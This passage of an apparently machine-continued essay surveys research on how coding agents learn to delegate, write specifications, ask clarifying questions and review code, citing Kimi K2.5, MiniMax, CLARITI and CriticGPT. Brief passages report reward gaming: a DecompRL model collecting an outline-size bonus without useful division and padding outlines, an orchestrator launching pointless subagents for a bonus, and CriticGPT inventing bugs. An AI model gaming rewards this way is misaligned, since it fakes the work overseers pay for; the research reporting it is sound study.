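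The evidence is indirect, though. *Kimi K2.5* reports no training run without the bonus, so readers can't tell how often collapse occurs or how bad it gets. It also reports no run that combines the bonus with ordinary tasks, and none whose step limit counts total steps. Those three runs would show how much the bonus, the choice of tasks and the step limit each contributed.

Serial collapse also reflects a model's habits more than its ability. Working alone may be the right choice when explaining the parts of a short task would take longer than doing them.

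Using three sets of tasks, Moonshot compared K2.5 working as a single agent with K2.5 directing a swarm of agents. In BrowseComp, the model has to find facts that are hard to find on the web. In WideSearch, it has to compile long lists of items from many sources, and the score combines how many of the items it finds with how many of its answers are right. The third set, Moonshot's own benchmark, includes downloading in bulk, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

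| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, the plain single agent failed any question on which it ran out of context. When the harness discarded the history each time it grew too long (middle column), the score rose by 14.3 points without any delegation. The swarm added only 3.5 more points, even though it could do much more work, since each subagent could take up to 100 steps of its own. Much of the apparent benefit of dividing the task may therefore come from having more context space. The speed gain is clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm needed at most a third of the single agent's time to reach a given score, and sometimes less than a quarter.

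The comparison uses K2.5 on both sides, so it measures the value of having subagents. Measuring the value of training the model to delegate would require an orchestrator that had the same tools and subagents but had never received the delegation reward.

None of this tests delegation in software. K2.5's 76.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 problems from SWE-bench, came from a single agent with a command line and a few file-editing tools. A search task often divides into independent parts, such as the rows of a table, but the parts of a program share files and depend on each other's interfaces. In the Bun port, instances of Claude wiped out each other's changes. Training on searches might never have included that problem, so good results on searches can't show that an orchestrator would divide a software project well.

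### Delegation by prompting

Claude had delegated research tasks before K2.5 appeared. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead instance of Claude sends subagents to search the web. Early versions sometimes launched 50 subagents for a simple question, which the engineers corrected mainly by adding rules to the prompt about how much effort to spend on a question. This problem was the opposite of serial collapse, because the model readily divided tasks when given a prompt and tools for doing so, but was bad at judging when this was worthwhile. Anthropic also thought that most coding tasks had fewer parts that could truly run in parallel than research did.

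Prompted delegation can nevertheless work on code. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish. When it delegates, it specifies the subagent's instruction, context, tools and model. The orchestrator can't do any of the work itself, so the experiment tests only how well the model delegates, not whether it would choose to.

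Ruan and colleagues tried this on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash as both orchestrator and subagent, their system, AOrchestra, solved 82 per cent at the first attempt. The same model solved 64 per cent in a simple reason-and-act loop and 56 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding harness. But with three attempts at each problem, mini-SWE-agent reached 85 per cent and AOrchestra 86 per cent. Delegation seems to have made the model succeed more reliably without enabling it to solve many new problems.

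The advantage also depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2 doing the subagents' work, AOrchestra solved 76 of 100 problems, while DeepSeek-V3.2 alone in mini-SWE-agent solved 84. A gap of that size could be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume from the Gemini result that delegation helps in general.

One of their experiments tested a single part of delegation, deciding what to tell each subagent. On 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching, reading files and reasoning over several steps, they varied only the context that the orchestrator passed on. Subagents scored 86 per cent when they received only their instruction, 84 per cent when they also received the orchestrator's whole history, and 96 per cent when the orchestrator chose what was relevant. The differences amount to five or six questions, but they fit the familiar experience that colleagues can miss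 things when given too little background and lose the main point when given too much.

A better prompt can also improve the division of work. Ruan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, study the orchestrator's runs and rewrite its instructions over five rounds. On GAIA, accuracy rose from 72.1 to 75.2 per cent, a gain of only five questions out of 165, and the average cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57. No weights changed, so the orchestrator was already capable of the improvement.

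### Delegation by imitation

To train an orchestrator by supervised fine-tuning, Ruan and colleagues recorded about 2,000 runs in which Gemini-3-Flash directed subagents. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to make the same decisions, by maximising

Σₜ log p(aₜ* | sₜ),

where aₜ* is what Gemini did at step *t* and sₜ is everything that had happened up to then. This is targeted training in its plainest form, since every example is an example of delegation.

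With Gemini-3-Flash as the subagent, training raised the small orchestrator's accuracy on GAIA from 57.0 to 68.5 per cent (from 94 questions to 113). Even before training, it scored higher than Gemini did in the simple reasoning loop (49.1 per cent), so a small model could evidently already divide a question well enough to help a stronger one.

It is less clear what the examples taught the orchestrator. After training, it made 56 per cent more attempts at subtasks, and the cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68. It may have learned to keep trying rather than to divide the question better. Training a second copy of Qwen3-8B on the same number of Gemini's runs without subagents would have helped to distinguish these two explanations. The trained orchestrator also never worked on software tasks, as the SWE-bench results come only from prompted models.

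Imitation clearly explains how Qwen3-8B improved, since it learned from examples that Gemini-3-Flash produced when prompted. It doesn't explain how Gemini-3-Flash became able to orchestrate.

### Searching for a better team

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept prompted subagents in *BOAD* but automated the choice of which ones to have. They suspected that a division of labour that seems natural to people, such as having one agent find the fault and another edit the code, might not suit a language model.

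Their method starts with a collection of subagent designs that a language model has written. In each round it picks a small team, prompts a model to act as orchestrator, and lets them work on real problem reports from software projects. It treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best while spending money on each trial. The designs it picks are those with the highest value of

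average score so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of the round and *n* is how often the method has tried that design. In round 50, a design that has averaged 0.6 over 20 trials gets 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23. One that has averaged only 0.4 over 4 trials gets 0.4 + 1.40 = 1.80, so the method tries the less familiar design first. Now and then it asks the language model for a new design to add to the collection.

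Assigning credit is a problem here too. If each subagent were scored by its team's success rate, a useless one could score well because it was often teamed with good ones. Xu and colleagues therefore ask a language model to read the record of each run and judge how much each subagent helped.

They report that the resulting teams beat both single agents and hand-designed teams on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench-Live, a collection of more recent problems, their system ranked second on the leaderboard at the time, using a model with 36 billion parameters. These results are better evidence about software than K2.5 provides, but they are about the harness. The search procedure changes the prompts and the choice of subagents, so the skill of selecting a good team lies in that procedure rather than in the model.

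### Training a model to divide a program into functions

Delegation doesn't require agents that search or run commands. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) trained models to divide competitive-programming problems into functions. One copy of the model reads the problem and writes only an outline of the program, giving each function's name, inputs and outputs, and a short description of what it should do. Another copy then writes each function without seeing the code for the others.

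This allows different versions of each function to be combined. If an outline has six functions and the model writes eight versions of each, those 48 short pieces of code can form 8⁶ = 262,144 different programs. Running programs on ordinary processors is much cheaper than generating text on specialised chips. During training, the researchers tested a random sample of up to 512 combinations for each outline.

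Each program earns an outcome reward of 1 or 0 from hidden tests, so nothing in it pays for modular code. Many programs share each outline, and the researchers combine their rewards with

f(r₁, …, rₙ) = β log((1/n) Σ exp(rᵢ/β)).

*f* is close to the average reward when β is large and close to the best reward when β is small. At β = 0.07, the value used for one of the models, an outline with one working program among 512 scores 0.56 and an outline with 64 scores 0.85, compared with plain averages of 0.002 and 0.125. The formula therefore gives substantial credit to an outline that leads to even one working program. When there are several outlines, the method calculates each one's credit as *f* over all the results minus *f* without that outline's results.

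Like Moonshot, the researchers trained one model at a time, first the one that writes outlines and then the one that fills them in. They also tried training both together, which *Kimi K2.5* argues against without testing, and found that the models' outputs lost their variety and learning stalled.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, solved 14 per cent of problems on the LiveCodeBench benchmark when it wrote whole programs within a budget of about 4,000 tokens. It solved 11 per cent when a prompt made it write an outline first and the functions separately, and 18 per cent with the same method after training with an outcome reward. Such a reward can therefore improve how well a model divides a program when the harness requires it to do so.

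Dividing a task may not be worth the trouble, since ordinary reinforcement learning on whole programs, using a common method called GRPO, did far better at small budgets.

| Tokens per problem | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 29% | 18% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 48% |

Decugis and colleagues present the method as a way to find solutions to very hard problems, and they say ordinary reinforcement learning is more efficient when the starting model is already good. Their trained model did worse than the starting model on easy problems.

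Their most telling result about the origin of the skill is that the model put fewer and fewer functions in its outlines as training went on. An outline with one function is just an instruction to write the whole program, so if this had continued, the model would have stopped dividing the task. When the researchers tried adding a bonus for larger outlines, the model found ways to get it without dividing the problem usefully. The paper contradicts itself on whether a smaller β speeds up or slows down the shrinkage, so it gives no dependable remedy.

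Moonshot describes the same two problems in a very different setting. When its orchestrator was rewarded for outcomes, it tended to stop delegating, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. When it received a bonus for delegating, it could launch subagents to no purpose. The agreement makes Moonshot's unpublished evidence for serial collapse more believable. Because the problems appear in both settings, their cause may have little to do with search or code. Dividing work immediately creates a risk that the parts won't fit together, while the benefit depends on dividing it well.

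Successful outlines could still include unnecessary functions. In one example the researchers give, the trained model divides a simple problem, finding the smallest number that is at least *n* and has only ones in binary, into six functions. It describes one of them as a placeholder for any additional logic. Because the outline led to correct programs, the reward did little to discourage this padding.

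### Dividing a task without delegating it

A single agent can also divide a task, by working out the parts and doing them in turn. This is a different problem from the one that K2.5's training addressed. Decugis and colleagues write the difference as two formulas. If *D* is the plan and I₁ to Iₙ are the parts, an author working alone produces them with probability

p(D) · Πᵢ p(Iᵢ | D, I₁, …, Iᵢ₋₁),

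so each part can take account of all the earlier ones. With separate workers, this becomes

p(D) · Πᵢ p(Iᵢ | D),

and the plan has to contain everything that one part needs to know about another. A lone agent that forgets to say how long a reset code should be can look at the table it has already written. A subagent that never sees the table has to guess.

An outcome reward might therefore discourage delegation but encourage planning. Bad delegation does a lot of harm to the result, which would explain why models trained with such a reward drift away from delegating. Bad planning harms a lone agent's results much less, because the agent can change the plan as it goes, and a good plan may save it from dead ends. After serial collapse, an orchestrator could still be dividing its work carefully in its own reasoning, which Moonshot's measurements of parallelism wouldn't detect.

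Coding models may inherit part of this ability from finished programs, which are a large part of what they learn from. Programmers divide their code into functions, although Decugis and colleagues found that only 65 per cent of the solutions in one set of competition problems contain any. Their small model could also write usable outlines before its special training, given one worked example in the prompt. But it had already been fine-tuned, so this doesn't show what the base model could do.

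One could test this directly with the tools they built by giving a base model ordinary reinforcement learning on whole programs, with no outlines or subagents, and saving checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint would write outlines for the same new problems, and a single frozen model would write the functions. If later checkpoints' outlines led to more working programs, the ability to divide a task would have improved as a by-product of learning to program. If their outlines were no better than the base model's, the improvement in their own programs would have to come from something other than better outlining.

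## Where does writing a specification before coding come from?

In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax released a coding model, M2.5, and made the unusually direct claim that its "Spec-writing tendency" had "emerged during training". According to MiniMax, M2.5 plans a project's features, structure and interface design before writing any code, as an experienced software architect would. The company didn't say how often earlier versions had done this or at what stage of training the habit appeared.

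Three weeks earlier, a post by MiniMax (2026) on the previous version, M2.1, had described how the company deliberately gives its models such habits. Its technical report from May, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), names writing specifications as one of them.

### An instruction that disappears before training

The M2 models learn to build applications partly from recorded runs in which a model builds an application from scratch. Human experts wrote the system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's request) for these runs. According to the technical report, the prompts encourage the model to write specifications before coding, keep a structured to-do list for complex tasks, and test its own work.

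MiniMax then deletes parts of the system prompt from the training example and keeps what the model did. It calls this *prompt distillation*. If *s* is the full system prompt, *x* the request and *y* the recorded run, the two steps are

sample y from p(y | s, x), then maximise log p(y | s′, x),

where s′ is whatever remains of the system prompt. Suppose a model writes a specification in 95 of 100 runs when told to, and in 10 of 100 when not told. If MiniMax deletes the instruction and trains on the first set of runs, the model sees 95 specifications in 100 responses to requests that never asked for one. It will start writing them unprompted. MiniMax is open about this aim: it wants the experts' practices to become default behaviour, so that the model relies less on prompts.

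This is targeted training by imitation, aimed at the habit of writing a specification first. It requires a model that already writes usable specifications when told to, as the models inside MetaGPT did in 2023. That model may not have been an M2 model. For office tasks, MiniMax copied runs from stronger "teacher" models, and for applications it refers only to "the model" that received the prompt. If a teacher wrote the specifications, the examples may also have taught some of the ability to write them.

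M2.5 probably trained on runs that began with a specification, but the documents don't prove it. The technical report covers every version from M2 to M2.7 and doesn't say which prompts were used for which version. The January post confirms that MiniMax was already deleting system prompts for M2.1, but doesn't list the practices they contained.

### Other rewards and filters

MiniMax takes its training tasks for work on existing projects from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It keeps accepted changes that come with tests. An agent then builds a runnable copy of each project, and MiniMax sorts the changes by type because each type needs its own reward. A bug fix succeeds if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. A new feature has to pass the tests that came with it.

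This reward doesn't depend on a written plan. But MiniMax also turns some bug fixes into test-writing tasks, where the model has to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. These tasks directly reward the part of a specification that states how to tell when the work is done.

MiniMax found that good test writing didn't develop on its own. Its *M2.1* (2026) reports that an earlier model, M1, kept writing tests that were too simple. In a harness like Agentless, which uses the model's own tests to choose among its repairs, many wrong repairs passed those tests. MiniMax blamed the design of its reward. For M2.1 it produced many test-writing examples, and the model then tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWT-bench, a benchmark for writing tests. Other things also changed between M1 and M2.1, so the improvement can't all be credited to those examples.

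Applications built from scratch have no existing tests, so MiniMax has another agent start the finished application, click through it and check whether it runs, whether its main functions work, and whether it looks professional. MiniMax then uses the pass rate to choose which runs to keep for training. The agent doesn't check any documents written along the way, so a specification makes a run more likely to be kept only if it leads to a better application.

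During reinforcement learning, each step receives

r = α · r_process + β · r_speed + r_perf,

where r_perf scores the result and r_speed pays for finishing sooner than a reference time. The speed term works against a long specification unless it saves more time than it takes to write. The process term penalises mixed languages and malformed tool calls, and it rewards "well-structured intermediate reasoning steps". A written plan might count as one of those, but MiniMax doesn't define the phrase. MiniMax's *Forge*, a post on the reinforcement learning behind M2.5, gives only the penalties as examples.

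In the February announcement, MiniMax also says this training taught M2.5 to "break down tasks optimally". It describes the specification habit that "emerged" as decomposing and planning a project before coding, so that habit overlaps with one MiniMax says it rewarded.

| Origin | What MiniMax's documents contain that fits | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited skill | A model wrote specifications when a prompt told it to | Sampling the base model with and without that prompt |
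| By-product | Rewards for working code and applications | Counting specifications at checkpoints, in a model that never saw the distilled runs |
| Task shaping | Whole applications, and neighbouring code changes merged into longer jobs | Replacing these with short tasks of similar difficulty |
| Targeted training | Prompts that call for a specification, partly deleted before training | Retraining without that one instruction |

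The documents don't rule out any of the four. Only the last involves a step aimed at the habit. If M2.5's data included those runs, the habit can't be purely a by-product, although reinforcement learning may have strengthened it afterwards. MiniMax may also have used "emerged" only to say when the habit appeared, without explaining why. In its January post, it uses "emerging" this way for words such as "wait" that become common during reinforcement learning.

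### Filling a gap or asking about it

A model writing a specification from a short request has to fill the gaps, either by making a decision itself or by asking. For the password page, it can decide that the reset link expires after thirty minutes, since many other values would work as well. But it can't work out whether the owner wants support staff to be able to reset a customer's password, so it has to notice that the request leaves this open and ask. MiniMax's claim about M2.5 concerns only the decisions a model can make itself.

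MiniMax's training data gives the model little practice in working out what a request leaves out. When a pull request's description omits something that the tests require, a model adds the missing information before training begins. For applications, MiniMax rejects requests that score poorly on clarity and completeness. The remaining requests already describe features, technology and interface design, so a specification based on them partly rearranges what the user supplied. The technical report doesn't describe a simulated user whom the model could ask questions during coding tasks.

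A simple calculation shows why this matters. The average gain in reward from asking is

m · g − c,

where *m* is the share of tasks that lack a fact the user could supply, *g* is how much that fact raises the chance of success, and *c* is the cost of asking, such as lost time. With invented values of m = 0.2, g = 0.5 and c = 0.02, asking gains 0.08 per task. Once somebody has filled in the missing facts, *m* is close to zero and asking loses 0.02. A reward for speed would then make questions rarer, however good the model was at thinking of them.

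Some of MiniMax's tasks do leave out information. It builds terminal tasks from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, strips out hints such as file paths, and prefers the versions with fewer hints and lower success rates. Its office tasks come in versions with different amounts of detail. But the model has nobody to ask during these tasks, so they teach it to search its workspace or make a sensible guess instead. In January MiniMax was still building a simulator of developers who give vague requirements and change them midway, which it planned to use in training. The company doesn't report how often M2.5 asks questions, so the effect of its training data on that habit is an inference.

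### What missing requirements cost

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) was an early attempt to measure how coding agents handle vague requests. It uses versions of the SWE-bench Verified problems with details missing, and tests separately whether models notice a gap, ask a useful question and use the answer. The models of the time had most trouble with the first step, telling complete reports from incomplete ones. When they did question a user about an incomplete report, they obtained important information, and their results improved by up to 74 per cent compared with working without asking.

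Even much stronger models perform far worse when requirements are missing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client unlimited questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and has the full requirements, and a supervising agent checks each reply for accuracy before the coding agent sees it.

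When the agent stops asking questions, the researchers copy the conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent builds the software with no further help, and the task counts as solved only if every acceptance test passes. In the other, it answers roughly five questions about what the client wants. Separating the runs prevents these questions from giving the agent hints while it builds.

With two of the models, Li and colleagues also tried leaving the client out, and supplying the complete requirements from the start.

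| Model | No client | Client to question | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column somewhat overstates the harm, because the tests require a particular way of starting the program and input and output formats that an agent can't always guess. A real client might have accepted a sensible alternative.

Even with unlimited questions, the two models solved 26 and 32 fewer tasks than when they had the complete requirements. Misunderstanding explains only part of this gap. The nine models in the study still gave wrong quiz answers about 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. Much of the rest probably came from questions that the agents never asked.

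### Do stronger models ask better questions?

In *SWE-Clar*, the models that understood the client best also tended to build working software most often. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 per cent on the quiz and solved 67 tasks, while GLM-5.3 Flash scored 73.2 per cent and solved 39. Across the nine models, the correlation between quiz scores and tasks solved was 0.89. Among OpenAI's models, quiz scores rose from 71.8 per cent for Luna to 78.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.5 for Astra.

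This fits the idea that asking good questions depends mostly on general ability, but the stronger models may also have had more training in asking them. The quiz about requirements also measures comprehension as well as questioning. Astra had an advantage because it helped write the tasks, the quiz and the acceptance tests, although two human reviewers checked them. The main limitation is that the prompt tells every agent to clarify the important details, so the study measures how well models question a client when told to, not whether they would do so unprompted.

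In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested question-asking separately from coding. One model read an incomplete problem report and wrote questions, GPT-5 answered them from the complete report, and a third model, the same in every run, attempted the repair. Apart from chance, any difference in results must therefore come from the questions. The third model resolved 22.4 per cent of 250 reports without questions, 29.6 per cent with questions from GPT-5 nano, and 35.6 per cent with questions from the larger GPT-5. Both question-writing models had the same instructions and asked roughly five questions per report, so the larger one seems to have asked better questions. The difference between them is only 15 reports, which is weak evidence by itself but agrees with the ranking in *SWE-Clar*.

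Models ask questions quite differently when no prompt calls for them. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies dialogues in which an assistant has to work out which object a user means. Before special training, the model asked a question in 51.9 per cent of the clear cases but only 26.1 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were unrelated to the ambiguity and offered further help, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, so counting questions would greatly overstate how often it sought clarification. These dialogues aren't about software, and a model may behave differently when it is about to write a program.

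### Rewarding the questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained a model to ask for missing details. To find out which omissions do the most damage, they first had GPT-5 rewrite problem reports with certain kinds of information left out. The repair model's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. They then estimated the importance of each kind of information using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the things that contributed to it. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure ranked highest, followed by details of how to implement the fix, though the estimates were too uncertain to establish a firm order.

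Next they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples of questions about incomplete reports, and applied reinforcement learning on 1,000 more reports. The reward for a set of questions was

r = ¼ (r_non-redundancy + r_diversity + r_answerability + r_relevance).

The first term is the share of questions that the report hasn't already answered. The second is the share that are neither generic nor repeated. The third is the share whose answers appear in the complete report, which stands in for what a user could be expected to know. The fourth weights each question by the kind of information it asks for. A set of questions that fails on any one of these receives nothing, so the model can't make up for redundant questions by asking ones that are easy to answer.

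None of these terms depends on whether the repair works. The researchers decided against an outcome reward because scoring each set of questions would have required a full repair attempt of up to 30 steps. The resulting model, CLARITI, is therefore a clear case of targeted training.

| Source of questions | Questions per report | Reports resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after imitation only | 1.5 | 24.2% |
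| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None needed (complete report) | – | 41.6% |

Imitation barely helped, but the reward added 12.6 points. CLARITI led GPT-5 by three reports, so the two are effectively level, but CLARITI asked 41 per cent fewer questions. That matters to users, and *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark tested on eleven coding agents, also penalises redundant questions. CLARITI devoted 26.4 per cent of its questions to the failure itself, compared with 10.2 per cent for GPT-5.

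A small model can evidently learn to ask questions as useful as a much larger model's without matching its general ability. But the comparison favours the small model, which had been trained on this exact task. With the same training, GPT-5 might again ask better questions.

Removing the reward term for answerable questions lowered success to 24.4 per cent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that questions users can't answer do harm by cluttering the repair model's context. But about 34 per cent of the questions from the model trained without that term were answerable, and GPT-5 nano did better with the same share, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

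Without the relevance term, success fell to 32.0 per cent. The researchers explain that a model would otherwise ask about whatever is missing most often rather than what matters most. The paper is inconsistent about which information is missing most often. Its table lists information about the error as missing from 65 per cent of the vague reports, which would make the most common gap also the most important, but its text gives that figure for expected behaviour.

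Other experiments suggest that training can improve when a model asks questions as well as which ones it asks. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for both, using 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks such as booking a restaurant, and reports more completed tasks in shorter dialogues. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, one trained version asked a question in every ambiguous case and in no clear one. The models had more trouble judging when to stop asking. In cases that called for three questions, a version trained on examples answered at the right point 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 34.2 per cent for one trained with ArCHer, a reinforcement-learning method.

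CLARITI showed a little of this restraint with one report about the plotting library Matplotlib. It asked nothing, while GPT-5 nano asked only for information already in the report and GPT-5 asked only questions that the complete report couldn't answer. CLARITI's reward has no term for asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think the behaviour was probably a by-product of penalising bad questions, although a single report is weak evidence.

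After training, CLARITI could spot surface gaps in a report, such as a missing error message, but it struggled to spot gaps that required a deep understanding of the code.

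## Does learning to write code also teach a model to review it?

A programmer who can build a password reset page can usually tell whether someone else's version works. If models are similar, review could be a by-product of learning to write code, and a model rewarded for passing tests would become a better reviewer without special training. Checking is also often less work than writing, because a reviewer can show that the page is faulty by finding one sequence of clicks that breaks it, while the programmer who wrote it had to get every sequence right.

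*Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) measures this difference on 100 LiveCodeBench problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B solved 63.0 per cent of them, but it could write a program that distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones for 87.0 per cent. On the hard problems, the figures were 32.4 and 76.5 per cent. Competition problems suit such checking because they define a correct answer exactly.

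*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. It considers evidence about review itself, but describes SWE-bench as the most direct evidence of what agents can do. SWE-bench measures how well a model repairs faults that have already been reported, usually with a description of their effects. A reviewer has to find out whether anything is wrong with a change that looks finished.

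A reviewer also has to leave sound code alone. Suppose 10 in 100 changes contain a serious fault, and a reviewer catches 8 of them but also objects to a fifth of the other 90. Then 18 of its 26 objections are false alarms. Training on bug fixes gives a model little practice at avoiding false alarms, because every task contains a bug.

### Training one copy to solve and another to check

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested, in mathematics, whether learning to solve problems also teaches a model to check solutions. They took three sizes of the model Qwen2.5, already trained to follow instructions, and gave two copies of each 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the same set of problems.

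One copy, the solver, earned a reward when its final answer matched the reference answer. The other, the checker, earned rewards only for judging its own answers. At each step, the checker answered 128 problems eight times each, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. The checker then judged some of these answers and earned a reward when its judgment matched the program's.

Chen and colleagues discarded malformed and very long answers, dropped problems on which all eight attempts had failed, and chose answers from many different problems. They also kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without that balance, a weak model could earn most of the reward by calling every answer wrong.

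Afterwards, both copies judged solutions that a different model had written.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Solver | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Before training, the smallest model scored below the 50 per cent that random guessing would give, and learning to solve problems hardly changed its score. The mid-sized model got worse at judging. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems does not make a model correspondingly better at checking solutions.

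The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, fits that conclusion less well. Learning to solve problems improved its checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training on checking itself. Three sizes are too few to show whether solving helps more as models grow, and the researchers lacked the resources to test larger ones. Still, the asymmetry nearly disappeared in the model closest in size to those people use for software.

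The smallest model's result is also less surprising because the training barely improved its ability to solve problems, and so could hardly have done much for its checking. When the researchers took the model's most frequent answer to each problem, its score on the MATH500 benchmark rose only from 52.2 to 54.2 per cent after training. On the 2025 AIME, a hard competition, its score fell from one problem in thirty to none.

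### Checking improved solving

The checkers solved problems about as well as the solvers, although nobody had rewarded them for solving problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, they scored 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4 per cent in order of size, against 20.2, 28.5 and 38.9 for the solvers. The checkers also wrote much less. The largest averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the largest solver.

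Chen and colleagues think the checkers had learned to notice when a solution was going wrong, and so did less unproductive double-checking. Another possible explanation is that checkers get plenty of practice at solving, because the easiest way to judge an answer is often to work out the problem and compare, whereas a solver can be rewarded without ever judging a finished answer. This would explain why training transferred only from checking to solving.

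The main comparison also leaves out the models' scores before training, so it shows that the two kinds of training ended up level but not how much either improved on the original model.

Adding the smallest model's judgments of its own answers to a majority vote among them raised the checker's score on MATH500 from 55.2 to 56.4 per cent, but lowered the solver's from 54.2 to 53.0.

Alternating between training on solving and training on checking worked best on average for two of the three model sizes. The largest model reached 40.3 per cent this way, compared with 38.9 for training on solving alone and 37.2 for mixing both rewards within every step. Even a developer that cares only about solving therefore has a reason to train checking, so a company could have given its coding model a lot of practice at judging programs without thinking of it as review training.

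### How far this applies to code

Chen and colleagues leave open whether the asymmetry exists outside mathematics. Review may be harder to learn as a by-product in code than in mathematics. Their checker had to give one of two verdicts, and half the answers it practised on were wrong. A code reviewer has to find each fault and explain it, usually in a change that is mostly sound. It also can't just write its own version and compare, since two correct programs may look nothing alike. But it can often run the code, which makes some faults easy to see.

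Nobody in this group of studies has run the same experiment on code review. The closest work trains models to check code rather than write it, and even a reward for checking can miss the part that takes the most skill. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write unit tests, which check small parts of a program. When they rewarded only the tests' functional correctness, the model failed to write effective tests for hard problems and for difficult branches, the paths a program takes only under certain conditions. They added rewards for covering those branches and for handling difficult samples. MiniMax had a similar problem with M1's overly simple tests.

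*ExecuCritic* (2026) trains one shared model as both coder and critic, with rewards that depend on running code. As in Shi and colleagues' work, checking has its own training signal and is not left to develop from writing programs.

A model that can recognise insecure code may still write it. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes an experiment with 89 programs that models had written and that Z3, a program for proving logical statements, had shown to be vulnerable. When asked to review their own programs for security, the models identified 70 of them as vulnerable, so they evidently had an ability that they had failed to use while writing. But every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100 per cent.

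### CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

By 2024, OpenAI was training models specifically to review code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer containing code, then writes comments on the answer's faults.

For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They were told to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

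Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did far worse, both on planted bugs and on ones that ChatGPT had produced naturally. Contractors agreed less often about critiques of this unaltered code, where nobody could be sure what there was to find. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the disagreement led to a poorer reward model.

The researchers also compared critique training with using a bigger model. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, so reviewing improves with general capability. But by what the researchers called a "naive" extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the test bugs came from the same process as its training bugs.

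A fairer comparison tested CriticGPT on naturally occurring bugs against a version of ChatGPT that started from the same checkpoint and had about as much further training. CriticGPT found more of the bugs and made fewer false claims, so the choice of training data mattered even when the amount was similar. However, the other model had trained on ordinary ChatGPT data, not on extensive programming. The experiment therefore shows that targeted training worked, but it doesn't rule out that practice at writing code would also have worked.

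Some of what CriticGPT learned applied outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to programming. Where it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, 6 per cent got a similarly low rating.

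CriticGPT also invented bugs. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to mention the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false one. To control this, the researchers generated many critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

reward score + *m* × number of quoted passages,

where raising *m* favours longer critiques. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. The code in these tests was usually short, with no project around it to search.

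### OpenAI's reviewer and the cost of a comment

In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for software work. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) states that the company trained the model specifically to conduct code reviews and find critical flaws, but doesn't specify the reward.

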